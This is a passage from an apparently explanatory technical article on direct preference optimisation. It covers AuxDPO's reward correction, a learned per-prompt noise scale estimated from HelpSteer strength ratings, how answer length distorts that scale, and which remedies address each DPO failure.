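If δ were unrestricted, it could fit every label by itself, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires the average of δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y|x) over the reference policy's answers to be zero. To a first approximation, the values of δ that meet this condition are the changes in reward that do not alter the best policy the model can represent.

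In the three-answer example, the gradients at the start are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires δ to be the same for y₁ and y₂. Setting δ for y₃ 1.5 lower than for the other two, and θ to −0.5, reproduces all three true gaps for any mixture of pairs. With beta at 1, this gives an average reward of 2.20, below the best policy's 2.42, because the correction is accurate only when beta is large and the policy stays near its starting point.

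AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons across three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on UltraFeedback or on part of each test dataset, then tested on how often they scored the correct or preferred answer above the wrong or rejected one. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. It scored 25.4 percent before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1 percent with DPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO.

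In another test, AuxDPO had a significant advantage when only the last layer or a small adapter was trained. This fits the theory, since having fewer trainable parameters makes the true reward harder to represent.

The theory fits full training less well because these models have far more parameters than the training data have answers. Unless the answers' gradients are linearly dependent, only δ = 0 meets the condition exactly, and the model could fit any rewards for the training answers without δ, at least near its starting point. The implementation for large models replaces the condition with a penalty on each batch and keeps δ from shrinking to zero. AuxDPO's gains on large models may therefore have another cause, such as δ offsetting doubtful labels so that the model fits them less closely.

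### One noise level for every prompt

People may agree easily about the answers to a factual question and much less about two poems. The Bradley-Terry model in DPO has no room for this difference. Khorasani and colleagues add a noise scale q(x) for each prompt:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/q(x)).

Ordinary DPO assumes that q is 1 everywhere. Suppose two prompts each have a pair of answers with a reward gap of 2, but q is 1 for the first prompt and 2 for the second. The better answer wins 88 percent of comparisons on the first prompt and 73 percent on the second, so DPO fits gaps of 2 and 1. With beta at 1, it multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7.4 on the first prompt and by 2.7 on the second. Using the true reward gap would multiply them by 7.4 on both.

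More choices between the same answers would not correct this. A gap of 2 with q at 1 predicts the same choices as a gap of 4 with q at 2, so the choices determine only the ratio of the gap to q.

#### Estimating the scale from strength ratings

Khorasani and colleagues use an additional piece of information. HelpSteer's annotators rated how strongly they preferred an answer, from 1 to 3. The main version of the method turns this rating, k, into a target for the margin:

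−log σ([r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) − k]/q(x)).

To estimate q, the researchers divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups. They calculate each pair's margin using the pilot that wasn't trained on its prompt. A small network then learns to predict q, restricted to values between 0.5 and 2, from the prompt. A pair pushes the predicted q up if its margin is below its target and down if it is above. The network stays fixed while the final model trains.

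Even with known targets, one pair cannot determine q, because a change in the reward gap can always offset a change in q. Three answers can determine it if people compare all three pairs and give each a strength of 1. The reward gap between the first and third answers must equal the sum of the other two gaps, but the targets do not add up this way, and the mismatch determines q. Excluding answers compared with themselves, no prompts in HelpSteer2 and only 12 in HelpSteer3 met the required condition. The network therefore has to infer q from similar prompts.

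A large q can mean that annotators disagree, that the task is hard, or that the pilots predict it badly, so Khorasani and colleagues stress that q is not necessarily a measure of human disagreement. An earlier version tried to predict the spread of annotators' ratings directly, but its predictions from the prompt correlated at only 0.015 with the actual spread. The model trained with those predictions still beat DPO in 56 percent of comparisons on 400 prompts, so a scale can be useful without accurately estimating noise.

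#### Length can look like noise

Variation in answer length can also change the estimate. Khorasani and colleagues prove this for two prompts with the same strength targets and the same average answer length, when the two answers in each pair are equally long. In one of their examples, answers to the first prompt have 6 or 12 tokens and answers to the second have 7 or 10, and the average is 8 for both. When the score is an average per token, every pair meets its target exactly.

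If the score is a sum, the margins vary twice as much on the first prompt. Without a penalty that pulls q toward 1, the fitted scale is twice as large for the first prompt as for the second, even though people's judgments do not differ. A penalty reduces the difference but does not remove it. Dividing by length makes the two scales equal in this example, but it introduces the leftover term when answers in a pair have different lengths.

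#### Tests of the learned scale

The table gives win rates, in percent, against ordinary DPO for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts. A separate reward model judged the answers.

| Training method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Strength targets | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| Strength targets, learned scale | 59.4 | 55.8 |
| Strength targets, division by length | 62.0 | 56.6 |
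| Strength targets, division by length, learned scale | 68.0 | 65.3 |
| SimPO | 61.0 | 58.9 |

The learned scale added 6.0 and 8.8 points when the loss was divided by length, but only about 1 point when it was not. In the second case, the scale came from pilot runs of a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, which may have limited the gain. On that smaller model, the learned scale added 8.3 and 5.3 points without division by length.

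On the 800 prompts, the length-normalized model with the learned scale beat the one with a constant scale 57.7 percent of the time. It also had a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval (21.6 against 17.8 percent). These results support adjusting the loss by prompt, but the main tests used one random seed. The method also requires training five extra models.

### What would remove each failure

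Collecting more labels for the same pairs would not remove any of these failures. The table compares three other remedies.

| Failure | New kinds of data | Larger model | Different loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinked answers | Yes, if new comparisons link them | No | Can only set a default |
| Likelihood displacement | Yes, if comparisons include the answers that gain probability | Unclear | Can limit it |
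| Reward the model cannot represent | Can help or hurt | Yes, if it can represent the reward | Yes, for small changes in the policy |
| Noise that varies by prompt | Yes, with strength ratings that determine the scale | No | Only with such information |

Developers can address the first two failures by having the model write new answers during training and comparing them with the old ones. If probability moves to a harmful answer, the model will start to write it, and that answer can then lose a comparison. But if the model cannot represent the true reward, new pairs also change the pair counts that determine which policy DPO learns. Adding many comparisons between mediocre answers could then make the best answer less likely, as the pairs of y₁ and y₃ did.
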